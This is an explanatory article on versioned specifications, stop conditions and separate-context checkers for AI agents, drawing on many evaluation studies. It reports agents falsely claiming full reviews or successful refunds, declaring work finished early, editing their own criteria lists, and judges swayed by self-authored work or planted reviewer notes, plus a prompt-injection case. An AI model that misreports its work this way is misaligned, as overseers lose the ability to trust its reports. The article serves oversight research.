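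A proof is the only form that covers inputs nobody has tried. It requires a mathematical model of the program and of the data, which few teams have for an export tool, and it can't show that E matches what the owner means by an email address. Bertrand Meyer's Design by Contract, which Chacón Sartori cites as a classical answer to the problem of fitting parts together, provides some of the same precision with less work. The programmer states what must hold before an operation (a precondition), after it (a postcondition) and at all times (an invariant), and the program can check these conditions whenever it runs. "The source table is unchanged" is a natural postcondition for an export tool.

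Most of the ten criteria can become tests, and probably should. The objective has to stay a plain sentence that a person or a model judges, because no script can check whether the accountant is able to work with the file.

### Why an agent can't certify that it has finished

An agent's final message is often wrong about what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models up to five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and repeated each job 20 times. The files fitted into every model's context window, and the researchers asked each agent in the prompt to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as read if the agent's tools had returned even one line that appears in no other file. Even by that lenient measure, agents left files unread in 68% of runs. In 53%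 of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 28% they didn't mention the gap.

Newer and stronger models also claimed full reviews they hadn't done. Claude Opus 5 did so in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the other 25. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

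An agent's closing message can also be wrong about the outcome. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program had compared the final database with the correct result. In airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failures ended with the agent announcing success, for instance claiming a refund that the database had no record of. Because most conversations succeeded, these false announcements occurred in only about 6% of all conversations. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they made up 3% of failures. The customer's ability to check may not explain the lower rate, because telecom was the only such domain and Advani warns that it also differs from the others in other ways.

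An agent can also be sincere, in the sense that its report fits everything it has checked, and still be wrong. Mehta ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 bugs. It submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of the fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs all five attempts failed, and the wrong fixes for a given bug closely resembled one another, which suggests that the model had misread the bug report in the same way each time. Rereading its own work wouldn't help with that. (OpenAI has since stopped relying on this benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, partly because some of its tests reject correct solutions, so a few of the 19 may have been right.)

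Cuadron and Gupta studied how mistakes affect later work on the same code. They gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on the same code. Each agent submitted its work when it believed it had fulfilled the request. Hidden tests then checked the work, but the agent didn't see the result. Agents typically submitted once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Only a few requests in a hundred introduced a new error, but requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code, and agents seldom repaired earlier errors. By the end, the code passed every test in 51% of chains. This rose to 59% when agents were told only "verification failed" after each failed request and given one chance to repair the code.

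### Four kinds of stop condition

Given this record, the success condition in the example depends on the checker's verdict on all ten criteria, not on the agent's opinion. The harness can also run the check before the agent starts and end the job if every criterion already holds. This would have stopped Mehta's models from editing code that was already correct.

A budget condition needs a number and a unit. For each code review in one of their experiments, Cuadron and Gupta allowed 60 model calls, 45 minutes of running tools and 90 minutes in total. "Don't spend too long on this" leaves the limit to the agent, and agents can handle limits oddly. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks early when it detected that it was nearing the end of its context window, a habit sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic gives this as an example of a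 weakness that later models may not have. Any agent that runs out of budget should say so in its final report and list the unmet criteria, or the user may assume it succeeded.

Failure conditions end a run that is no longer making progress. In the example, the run ends after five failed checks in a row on one criterion. Repetition can also be used as a failure condition. Mehta tested a rule that triggers when an agent repeats any sequence of three commands at least three times. It caught all five tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro never submitted anything, with no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5. A limit of 245 steps caught only four of the five, and much later in the run. The instruction "Stop if you get stuck" is weaker than either rule, because an agent that keeps trying the same thing has evidently not concluded that it is stuck.

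A human-decision condition lists the questions that the agent may not settle alone. For example, if a customer has typed an email address into the name field, criterion 7 of version 1 requires the address in the output and criterion 8 forbids it, so the owner has to choose. Such contradictions are easy to write without noticing. The harness can enforce the budget and failure conditions by counting, but it relies on the agent or a failed check to discover a conflict between criteria.

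### Anthropic's list of failing features

The best-known harness built around a written list of criteria comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025. Anthropic had asked agents to build large web applications from a single sentence, such as a request to clone its chat site, claude.ai. Even Claude Opus 4.5 with compaction fell short in two ways. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, so in the next session the agent had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much already worked and declare the job done.

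Anthropic's remedy gives the first session different instructions from all the others. This "initializer" writes no features. It expands the user's sentence into a list of over 200 features, creates a progress file in which later sessions record what they did, writes a script called init.sh that starts the application, and makes a first commit in Git. Each feature is an entry in JSON, a strict text format for data, with a description, the steps for trying it out and a field called "passes". The initializer sets that field to false for every entry. Criterion 8 would look roughly like this:

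```
{
  "description": "No email addresses in the output",
  "steps": ["Export the sample table",
            "Search customers.csv for email addresses"],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every later session picks one feature, builds it, tests it, updates the progress file and leaves the code in working order. It may change an entry's "passes" field but may not remove or reword the entry, so it has to deal with every entry still marked false before declaring the project finished. Anthropic chose JSON for the list because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. JR Academy, a programming school that teaches the method, calls the list "an immutable end-to-end feature list" and presents it as the way to stop agents from declaring success too early.

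As a reference for checking, the list has the same two gaps as Spec Kit's files. An agent wrote it, so most of the 200 features are guesses until the user has read them, and the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) reports that agents tended to rely on narrow tests of the code while the feature still failed for a user, so Anthropic had them operate the application through an automated browser. This gives the agent better evidence, but the agent still decides whether the feature passes. In a later design, Anthropic divided the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and the generator and evaluator agree on a contract before each stage.

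The ban on editing is also only an instruction, and agents break instructions they can see. If the list is under version control, a script can compare it before and after each session and reject any change other than "false" to "true". Keeping the "passes" fields in a separate file would be simpler, because the specification could then be read-only.

### How the file reaches the agent

In Anthropic's harness, the agent itself fetches the file. In a sample session in BestHub's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, the agent first checks which folder it is in, then reads the progress file and then the feature list. Because each session is short and covers one feature, one reading may be enough for the whole session.

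In a longer session, compaction can shorten what the agent has read, so the harness has to pin the specification, sending it to the model with every call. Version 1 of the customer export is short enough to send whole, but a list of 200 JSON entries would probably exceed 10,000 tokens, most of them about features that the current session won't touch. A sensible division is to keep the objective, constraints and stop conditions in every prompt and let the agent read the criteria for its current work from the file.

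The harness should also load a numbered version of the specification, rather than whatever the file contains at that moment, and record the number in the session's log. If the owner approves version 2 while an agent is working, the safest course is to end the session and start a new one, because some models in Menon and colleagues' simulation ignored a change of version mid-session.

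## How a fixed version makes drift measurable

If the session log records which version of the specification each check used, the shop owner can compare scores over time. But a lower score may mean that the agent's work got worse or that the specification became stricter, and a score can stay steady if the work got worse while the specification became more lenient. If the owner kept the old version, they can score the new work against it and subtract the old score to measure how much the agent's work changed.

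### Splitting a change in score

Let c(o, s) be the share of the criteria in specification version s that output o meets. People who evaluate language models already use such shares. InfoBench, a benchmark described by Malaquias (2026), in *Prosa*, breaks each instruction into pass/fail requirements and scores a model by the share it fulfils. If o1 and s1 are the earlier output and version, and o2 and s2 the later ones, then:

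```
c(o2,s2) - c(o1,s1)
    =  [ c(o2,s1) - c(o1,s1) ]     change in the work
    +  [ c(o2,s2) - c(o2,s1) ]     change in the standard
```

The equation always holds because c(o2,s1) cancels out. Computing that term means checking the new output against the old file, which few teams would normally do. A team that has overwritten s1 can't do this, so it can measure only the sum of the two changes.

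In an invented example, the first customer export, o1, meets eight of the ten criteria in version 1. It fails the other two because it turns "Weiß" into "Weiss" and takes three minutes instead of one. The agent rewrites the export to make it faster, but the result, o2, is still too slow and still changes names. It now also lists some customers twice and puts email addresses next to their names. Someone then approves a version 2 that no longer forbids duplicates or email addresses.

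| Output | Specification | Criteria met | c(o, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Version 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| o2 | Version 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| o2 | Version 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

Worse work lowered the score by 0.20, and the lower standard raised it by 0.15. An owner who sees only the reported scores therefore sees a small drop, from 0.80 to 0.75.

A stricter standard lowers the score even when the work stays the same. If the owner had kept o1 and added two criteria for features it didn't have, the score would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.67.

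The arithmetic doesn't show whether an edit was justified. Dropping the time limit because three minutes turned out to be fine would also raise the score, and that edit would be reasonable. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) recommends that tools show revisions of acceptance criteria as diffs, which lets a person judge each one. A cruder safeguard is to report the number of criteria next to the score. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a codebase that agents keep developing, does this with tests and treats a falling test count as a warning sign even if the pass rate is stable. But the count doesn't change when someone keeps a criterion and weakens its wording.

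### Why the old version has to be the yardstick

The same change can also be split by updating the standard first. The old export had no duplicates and no email addresses, so it met both criteria that version 2 drops. It meets six of the eight criteria in version 2, for a score of 0.75, the same as the new export. Measured this way, the work hasn't declined, because the new faults don't violate any criterion in version 2.

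Both calculations give the same total loss of 0.05. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) found the same ambiguity in real data. They studied systems that earn a point only when both their answer and their supporting evidence are right. Switching to a better source of evidence raised the score by 9.61 percentage points. The evidence accounted for 7.92 points of that gain if they replaced it first, and 9.08 if they replaced the answers first. They could do both calculations only because they had saved the answers and the evidence from both conditions.

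One established compromise is to average the two orders. In the export example, that gives a loss of 0.10 from the work and a gain of 0.05 from the standard. The average is a poor measure of drift because half of it depends on the weakened file, though it may be a fair way to share out credit. The comparison should use the version that was in force when the agent did the work. If the owner has deliberately changed the objective, later work should be measured against version 2.

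### What else has to stay fixed

The score also depends on the checker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. The newer Qwen model was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor. The newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, although it wrote a specific justification for each. These models scored on a scale, and yes-or-no verdicts may be less affected. Still, a team that replaces its checker should run the new one on both old and new outputs, so it must keep old outputs as well as old specifications.

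The wording of the criteria affects the measured size of a change, even when the same model does the checking. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), one judge model scored the same 270 conversations under four successive versions of a rubric. Scores declined slightly at GPT-4o under all four, by 0.13 to 0.30 points depending on the version.

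The share of criteria met also depends on how finely the author divides them. If someone replaces the ban on email addresses with two criteria, one for the name column and one for the city column, the new export breaks only the name criterion. It now meets 7 of 11 criteria, so its score rises from 0.60 to 0.64 although the requirement is the same. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has a model improve rubrics step by step, and lets it split a criterion only if each part can fail while the others pass. That rule prevents duplicates but would allow this split.

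### Weights and critical criteria

An email address in the accountant's file is a worse fault than a slow export, but the plain share of criteria met counts them equally. The usual remedy is to give each criterion a weight and divide the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. If the email criterion has a weight of 5 and the others 1, the old export scores 12 out of 14, or 0.86, and the new one scores 6 out of 14, or 0.43. Under version 2, the new export still scores 0.75. The decline in the work therefore lowers the score by 0.43, and the lower standard raises it by 0.32.

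The weights belong in the versioned file. Otherwise someone could lower the 5 to a 1 and raise the new export's score to 0.60 without changing the criteria. Some rubrics also give faults a negative weight. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) subtracts these penalties from the credit for desired content and divides the result by the maximum credit available. Enough desired content can still offset the penalty for a serious fault.

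If nothing should make up for failing a criterion, the file can mark it as critical, so that any breach means rejection. The strictest policy treats every criterion this way. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a task as complete only if every requirement passes and everything that worked before still works. This rule is sensible for accepting work but useless for tracking the customer export, because both exports fail and the decline from eight criteria to six does not show. It makes more sense to report the critical criteria separately, next to the share.

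### SLUMP: a fixed checklist for a moving conversation

*When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the largest direct test of these ideas on coding agents, measures how much faithfulness an agent loses when its user reveals a design gradually. The paper calls this loss SLUMP, for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification". SLUMP corresponds to the change in the work described above, because it compares two outputs against one fixed standard.

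The researchers drew 20 machine-learning papers at random from two 2025 conferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each paper into a full specification, and then into a checklist of components. A typical component is one calculation, with its formula, its inputs and outputs, and the parts of the program it has to connect to. The researchers froze the 20 checklists, which contained 371 components in total, before any agent started work.

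The model also wrote a script of about 60 requests for each paper. The requests begin with a vague idea, change parts of the design along the way, and end with the published method. When working from a script, the agent saw neither the paper nor the checklist. In a control condition, it received the whole paper in a single prompt. Claude Code and Codex each worked on every paper under both conditions, for a total of 80 runs.

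A judge model then searched the finished code for each component and rated it 0 (absent), 1 (wrong), 2 (simplified), 3 (equivalent) or 4 (faithful). Yan and colleagues computed three measures:

```
MCF   =  (r1 + r2 + ... + rN) / N
DIR   =  symbols reused / symbols available
IF50  =  1/2 * (MCF / 4)  +  1/2 * DIR
```

Mean component faithfulness (MCF) is the average rating r over a paper's N components. The dependency integration ratio (DIR) is the share of functions and classes provided by the program's modules that later code uses. A low DIR means that the agent bypassed or rewrote its own earlier work. Implementation faithfulness (IF50) weights MCF and DIR equally.

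| Platform and condition | MCF (0 to 4) | DIR (0 to 1) | IF50 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gradual requests | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code, whole paper at once | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex, gradual requests | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
| Codex, whole paper at once | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

The gap in IF50 is 0.116 for Claude Code and 0.071 for Codex. Claude Code did better with the whole paper on 16 of the 20 papers, and Codex did better on 14. About a third of Claude Code's gap comes from the component ratings (MCF) and the rest from DIR. Codex implemented the components equally well under both conditions, so nearly all of its gap comes from DIR. The size of the IF50 gap therefore depends heavily on weighting the two measures equally, even though MCF is the one closest to a share of criteria met.

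One of the papers describes a neural network for large biomolecules. By the 40th request, the user had settled that each layer must update three kinds of data, including coordinates. The agent built a module that did this, but its final program bypassed the module and no longer updated the coordinates, so the judge rated the component 2. The agent that had the whole paper from the start got a 4. Someone who had watched the module being built would have had good reason to think the requirement had been met.

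Low scores are meaningful only if the scripts supplied what the checklists required. A separate audit found that an agent could work out 358 of the 371 components from the conversation, although many were never stated in full in any one request. The judge's ratings also look reliable. Two people independently rated 120 components. They agreed exactly with the judge on 92% and 87% of them, and with each other on 88%. The judge's most common serious error was calling a component absent when the code was there, probably because it could make only eight searches or other tool calls per component.

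In the runs with gradual requests, the share of the agents' own tests that passed correlated only weakly with IF50, so these tests were a poor way to detect drift. An agent that has misunderstood a design will tend to write tests that match its misunderstanding, and its code will pass them.

### What SLUMP does not settle

SLUMP compares the final programs of two separate runs and does not track drift within a session. If a component is missing, the agent may have misread the tenth request or lost the component while handling the last one. The scripts are also synthetic. A model wrote them to lead exactly to the published method, and real users are less orderly.

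It also isn't clear that gradual requests are the cause. Feng and colleagues found the opposite effect in FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 programming tasks in existing projects. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, completed 40.3% of the tasks when they had all the requirements at the start, and 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. Reports of failures along the way raised the completion rate to 64.1%.

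The two benchmarks differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Each new request in FeatureLoop gave the agent another full turn at the code, but an agent with the complete specification had only one session. The evaluator also tested the program before each request and asked only for what was still missing, so the agent learned something about its progress. Requirements in FeatureLoop only accumulate, whereas later ideas in SLUMP's scripts replace earlier ones, and the agent has to work out which still count. That may be harder, although neither study tested it separately.

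FeatureLoop tracks what happens within a run by keeping every earlier requirement and checking it again at each stage. Of the requirements that had already passed, 11.4% failed a later check. After 20.9% of successful repairs, another requirement that the user had already stated was still unmet. A team can watch for drift as it happens by checking every session's output against all of version 1 of its own specification, instead of only the criterion the agent has just worked on.

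Much less is known about drift in ordinary projects. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* leaves measuring this drift to future research and suggests starting with changes that modify both a specification and its code.

### ProjectGuard

Yan and colleagues also built a remedy, ProjectGuard, which keeps a record of the project outside the chat. After each turn, a model extracts what the user has settled and stores it in small text files, separating designs from implementation decisions and supporting material. The model is meant to leave out proposals the user never accepted. A second record, generated from the code, lists the program's files, functions and classes. Before each request, ProjectGuard uses both records to write a brief for the agent, with the commitments that apply and the existing modules it should reuse. If the context window looks too full for the job,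 ProjectGuard starts a new session and loads the records there.

With ProjectGuard, Claude Code's average component rating under gradual requests rose from 2.718 to 3.000, closing 90% of the gap with agents that had the whole paper, which averaged 3.031. Of 371 components, the number that were fully faithful rose from 118 to 181, and the number that were wrong or absent fell from 72 to 49.

The 90% is an average over all papers, and individual papers varied widely. Ratings improved on 13 of the 20 papers and got worse on three, and the median paper recovered only 35% of its gap. Where the original gap was tiny, a small change produces a large percentage, so the figures for individual papers can be misleadingly high or low. Codex had almost no gap in component ratings to close, and those ratings barely moved, but its reuse of earlier code improved on 15 of the 19 papers with usable data.

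The experiment can't show how much of this comes from having a file, because ProjectGuard also restarts sessions and briefs the agent before every request, and Yan and colleagues did not test the parts separately. *MemTrace* (2026), which describes a later memory system for coding agents, removed parts one at a time and found that persistent storage alone was not enough. The stored notes also needed structure and links to the current state of the code. *StateHarness* (2026) reports that a similar external record helped agents resolve more issues on one benchmark, but the agents also broke more previously passing tests.

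Like the Pokémon agent's notes, ProjectGuard's files serve as reminders for the agent, not as a fixed reference for measuring drift. They are evidence that an external record can reduce drift, but measuring the reduction required the frozen checklist.

### Fidelity probes: testing the specification itself

A fixed reference can also be used to measure changes in a specification. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) deals with old business software whose owners want to replace it but first need an accurate description of what it does. The code is the fixed reference, and the specification is what changes.

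A probe is a question about the program's behaviour with an answer taken from the code. For example, it might ask what base discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, where the code gives 15%. One call to a language model answers the question from the specification alone, and another compares that answer with the code's. If they disagree, the specification either contradicts the code or has a gap, meaning it lacks the information needed to answer. Fidelity is the share of probes on which the answers agree.

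The main experiment covered 15 programs from a public credit-card application written in COBOL. Before each of seven revisions, a model generated new probes, and another model call used the failures to correct the specification. A separate set of 911 held-out probes stayed the same throughout, and the model that revised the specification never saw them. At first, 535 of the 911 answers agreed with the code, 120 contradicted it and 256 revealed gaps. At the end, 806 agreed, 46 contradicted the code and 59 revealed gaps, so fidelity, the share that agreed, rose from 0.59 to 0.88.

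Holding back some probes makes the score more trustworthy. In a variant that reused one set of probes for every revision, the specification scored on average 3.7 points higher on those probes than on the held-out ones. The variant still scored 0.91 on the held-out probes, slightly higher than the main method, so reuse inflated the score without making the specification worse. Similarly, an agent that has read every test may do better on the tests than on the requirement behind them.

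The unchanging set also showed why progress slowed. If F is the current fidelity, p the share of failing probes that a revision repairs and q the share of agreeing probes that it breaks, then:

```
new F  =  F  +  p * (1 - F)  -  q * F
```

When most answers already agree, a revision can break many more answers than it can repair. In the last revision of the 13 programs that didn't depend heavily on other programs, the model repaired 19 of the 51 failing probes (37%) and broke 21 of the 734 that had agreed (3%). At those rates, repairs and breakages cancel out at a fidelity of about 0.93, which is where the score had settled. Across all 15 programs, 21 probes improved and 21 got worse, so the total stayed the same even though 42 verdicts changed. The share of criteria met can hide the same kind of change, so a team should store the verdict on every criterion along with the total.

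The score can rise when an edit makes the specification wrong. In a related run, the specification correctly stated that leaving the administrator's menu takes the user to the sign-on screen. The probe's reference answer was wrong, so the model changed the correct sentence to match it, and the comparison counted this as an improvement. Human checks found few wrong reference answers, but an expert who reviewed 30 edits found that 5 had introduced false claims.

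### Requirements nobody wrote down

Fidelity probes can find some missing requirements, because working code contains rules that its specification omits. If the shop already had an old export program that sorted customers by name, a probe could reveal that rule, but the owner would still have to decide whether it matters. Of 600 probes, 242 found gaps in the official documentation of Redis, a widely used database, though some of these gaps were details that the documentation was never meant to cover.

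A requirement that is in neither the code nor the file doesn't affect any of these scores. Suppose the export meets all ten criteria but stores its text in a form that the accountant's spreadsheet program misreads, so that "Weiß" appears as "WeiÃŸ". The export scores 1.00, but the accountant can't use the names. If an earlier export opened correctly, the work has got worse, yet neither part of the split shows a change.

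Such omissions are probably common in first versions. FeatureLoop's 61 tasks had 147 groups of requirements that came after the opening request, and 85 of those groups depended on information missing from the earlier conversation. The benchmark's designers planned those stages, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often real users leave things out, but the designers started from feature requests that people had posted publicly.

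Once the accountant complains, the owner can add a criterion for the text encoding and save the specification as a new version. If someone kept the exports, checking them against the new version will show which session introduced the fault.

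## How a checker works without seeing the conversation

A checker needs only the specification, the output and a way to inspect it. Several experiments suggest that the checker should not see the conversation in which the agent produced the work, because a model that has read the agent's reasoning tends to judge more leniently.

### One checking cycle

The first customer export turned "Weiß" into "Weiss" and ran for three minutes instead of one. To check it, the harness starts the checker with an empty context window and gives it version 1 of the specification, customers.csv, the export tool, and copies of the source table from before and after the run. The checker also gets tools to open files, query the table and run the export. The harness withholds the chat history, the agent's reasoning and the closing message in which the agent says everything works.

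The checker takes the criteria one by one. For each, it gathers evidence, compares that evidence with the wording and records a verdict. To judge the names, it compares every name in the file with the source table. To judge the time limit, it exports 50,000 customers and times the run. Its report could look like this:

```
Specification version 1, check 1: 8 of 10 criteria met
   7  not met   source has "Weiß, Anna", file has "Weiss, Anna"
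  10  not met   50,000 customers took 3 min 4 s, limit 1 min
```

The harness gives the report to the agent, which revises its work, and the cycle starts again. A more detailed report helps the agent fix more failures. In the experiment with chains of 20 coding requests, Cuadron and Gupta found that agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their failed requests when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. The repairs also broke working code. When agents received the bare message after every failed request, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, which is another reason for every check to cover all ten criteria.

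A checker with tools may find the conversation on its own, even if the prompt leaves it out. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers could find planted bugs without a specification. Google's Gemini command-line tool read the experiment's specification files from the disk before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat the test in a sandbox. In a coding project, the agent's progress notes often sit in the same folder as the code, where a checker could read them. Cuadron and Gupta avoided this problem by running their hidden tests in a separate container that received only what the agent had committed to Git.

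### Anthropic's Outcomes feature

Anthropic sells this cycle as a ready-made part of Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the user submits a description of the result and a rubric, and the agent starts work from the description. Once the agent has produced something, the harness starts a grader in a separate context window so that the agent's earlier choices don't influence the verdict. The grader scores each criterion independently and explains what passed and what failed. Users see this explanation but not the grader's internal reasoning.

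The cycle repeats up to a limit, which is 3 iterations by default and 20 at most. Each evaluation ends with one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | The output meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| needs_revision | The output falls short and iterations remain | The agent starts another iteration |
| max_iterations_reached | The limit is used up | The agent gets one last turn, without another evaluation, and the session goes idle |
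| failed | The rubric doesn't fit the output, for instance because it contradicts the description | The session goes idle |
| interrupted | The user stopped the work | The user can set a new outcome |

The status "failed" indicates a fault in the instructions, though it is easy to misread as a verdict on the agent's work. Bad work that never improves ends in "max_iterations_reached". The agent's claims in the last turn after the iteration limit also need care, because nobody checks them.

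*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial on Anthropic's developer site, shows a complete run in which the agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The description listed seven topics, including "named-operator economics". The rubric was stricter on that topic and required a charging company's net profit or loss from its latest annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the filing itself on the US securities regulator's website. The grader also had to open every cited page and search it for the quoted words.

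The grader rejected the first draft for two reasons. The brief discussed the fees that utilities charge for peak demand without giving a figure, and it cited a news site for the net loss of EVgo, a charging company. The agent added a figure and cited a document on the regulator's website instead, but the grader rejected this version because the document was a press release that EVgo had filed there. The agent then cited the financial statements, and the brief passed the third check, 13 minutes after the start. The first draft would probably have been good enough if judged by the description alone.

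A single demonstration that Anthropic chose to publish doesn't show how often the grader is right. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default. If a criterion only requires the brief to cover peak-demand fees, the grader can skim the text, see a paragraph on the subject and mark the criterion as met. They recommend wording each criterion so the grader must produce evidence, such as a figure or a page it has opened. They also suggest ruling out likely shortcuts (their rubric bans copies of a dead page on other sites) and listing what the grader should ignore, since it may otherwise keep objecting to style.

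The user can send the agent messages while it works, but the grader has only the rubric and the output, so those messages don't change how it grades. If the shop owner writes in the chat that names may lose their special characters after all, the grader will still reject "Weiss". To change that, the owner has to interrupt the run and set a new outcome with a new rubric.

Anthropic reports in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) that the feature increased success rates by up to 10 points over ordinary repeated prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. On internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or define success. It also doesn't separate the effect of the grader's fresh context from the effects of a detailed rubric and extra attempts, each of which could improve results on its own.

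### How the conversation biases a verdict

Suppose the agent had explained in the chat that it writes "Weiss" because old spreadsheet programs garble the letter ß. A checker that had read this sensible argument might let the name pass, but one that has only the criterion and the file would have no reason to.

A model can favour work just because of where the work appears in its context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code changes and other actions. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message in a new context. In the other conditions, the work appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply. The models tended to rate the same work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own.

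For code, the project's tests showed which changes were correct, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated good changes from bad using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the change in a new context, 0.92 when the change was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. Ratings of wrong changes rose more than ratings of correct ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. In another test, models wrote insecure code after reading malicious instructions hidden in a project, and were then five times as likely to approve that code if it appeared as their own.

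Telling a model in a new context that it had written the code, or that another model had, typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. So a harness can avoid the bias by starting a new conversation, but not by disguising the author's name in the same one. Longer reasoning before the rating didn't reliably help.

When models rated other models' code in the self-review format, the AUROC was 0.99 again. A team could therefore easily miss the problem if it tests a self-reviewer on a ready-made collection of others' mistakes, because the reviewer will look better than it is. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, and did not test long agent sessions or compacted histories.

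A conversation can also mislead by looking like evidence. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating checking programs, contains a neat example from customer service. The agent had to verify a customer's identity and log the verification in a database. The researchers took a successful run and removed the logging step. The database now had no record, but the dialogue still showed the agent asking for a date of birth and the customer giving it. A checking program written by an ordinary coding agent accepted the dialogue as proof and passed the run. The one that Veritas generated looked for the database record and rejected the run, in agreement with the benchmark's official verdict. (It did use the agent's history for steps that leave no trace in the database, such as searching a knowledge base.)

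### Hints from other sources

A checker that never sees the chat may still receive a note from an earlier reviewer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a note on four judge models that could run code and query databases. The models first decided whether an agent had completed its task, then judged the same run again with one added sentence saying that a "domain expert" had confidently reached the opposite verdict. They reversed up to 40% of their initially correct verdicts.

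The judges often investigated and reached the correct conclusion, then followed the expert's note anyway. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the expert and failed the run. Brown and colleagues attribute 67% of one Claude judge's harmful reversals, and 75% of the other's, to this pattern. The Claude judges were more likely to give in when they had investigated for longer. Smaller models more often stopped early or invented evidence. A weak remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run still reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

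A one-line warning against trusting earlier reviews cut harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. But it also cut helpful corrections, where notes led a mistaken judge to the right verdict, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore want judges to weigh hints against the evidence rather than never receive them, though they found that only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. For a checker with written criteria, withholding earlier verdicts, including the agent's own "all ten criteria met", seems the safer default. This is also a good reason to start a new grader for every pass, as Outcomes does.

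### Cross-Context Review

If the conversation biases a reviewer, a new session of the same model should find more errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 artifacts by Claude Opus 4.6: ten each of pieces of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions, with three runs of each.

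Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines two ways of being right. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found:

```
precision  =  matching findings / all findings
recall     =  planted errors found / all planted errors
F1         =  2 * precision * recall / (precision + recall)
```

A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything, which lowers precision, or by reporting only the most obvious error, which lowers recall. Reviews in a fresh session averaged 4.5 findings per artifact, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. This gives a precision of about 0.31, a recall of 0.28 and an F1 of 0.29. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the F1 in the table differs slightly.

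| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent with context | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Repeated review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

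Only the fresh session's advantage over the repeated review is robust (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Its difference from the subagent could be due to chance (p = 0.057), and its difference from a single review in the same session could very easily be (p = 0.26).

The first version of the paper made stronger claims, based on the first of the three runs, the only one in which the fresh session did best. Song later discovered that in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded that run because nobody could confirm that the findings came from the model. The run had poor results, and including it would have made all three advantages significant.

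All four scores are low. Even the best condition missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors, and more than two thirds of its findings matched none. The scoring may partly explain this, because an automatic matcher matched findings by line number and keyword and counted real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms. The keywords were Korean, and the reviews weren't all in the same language, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

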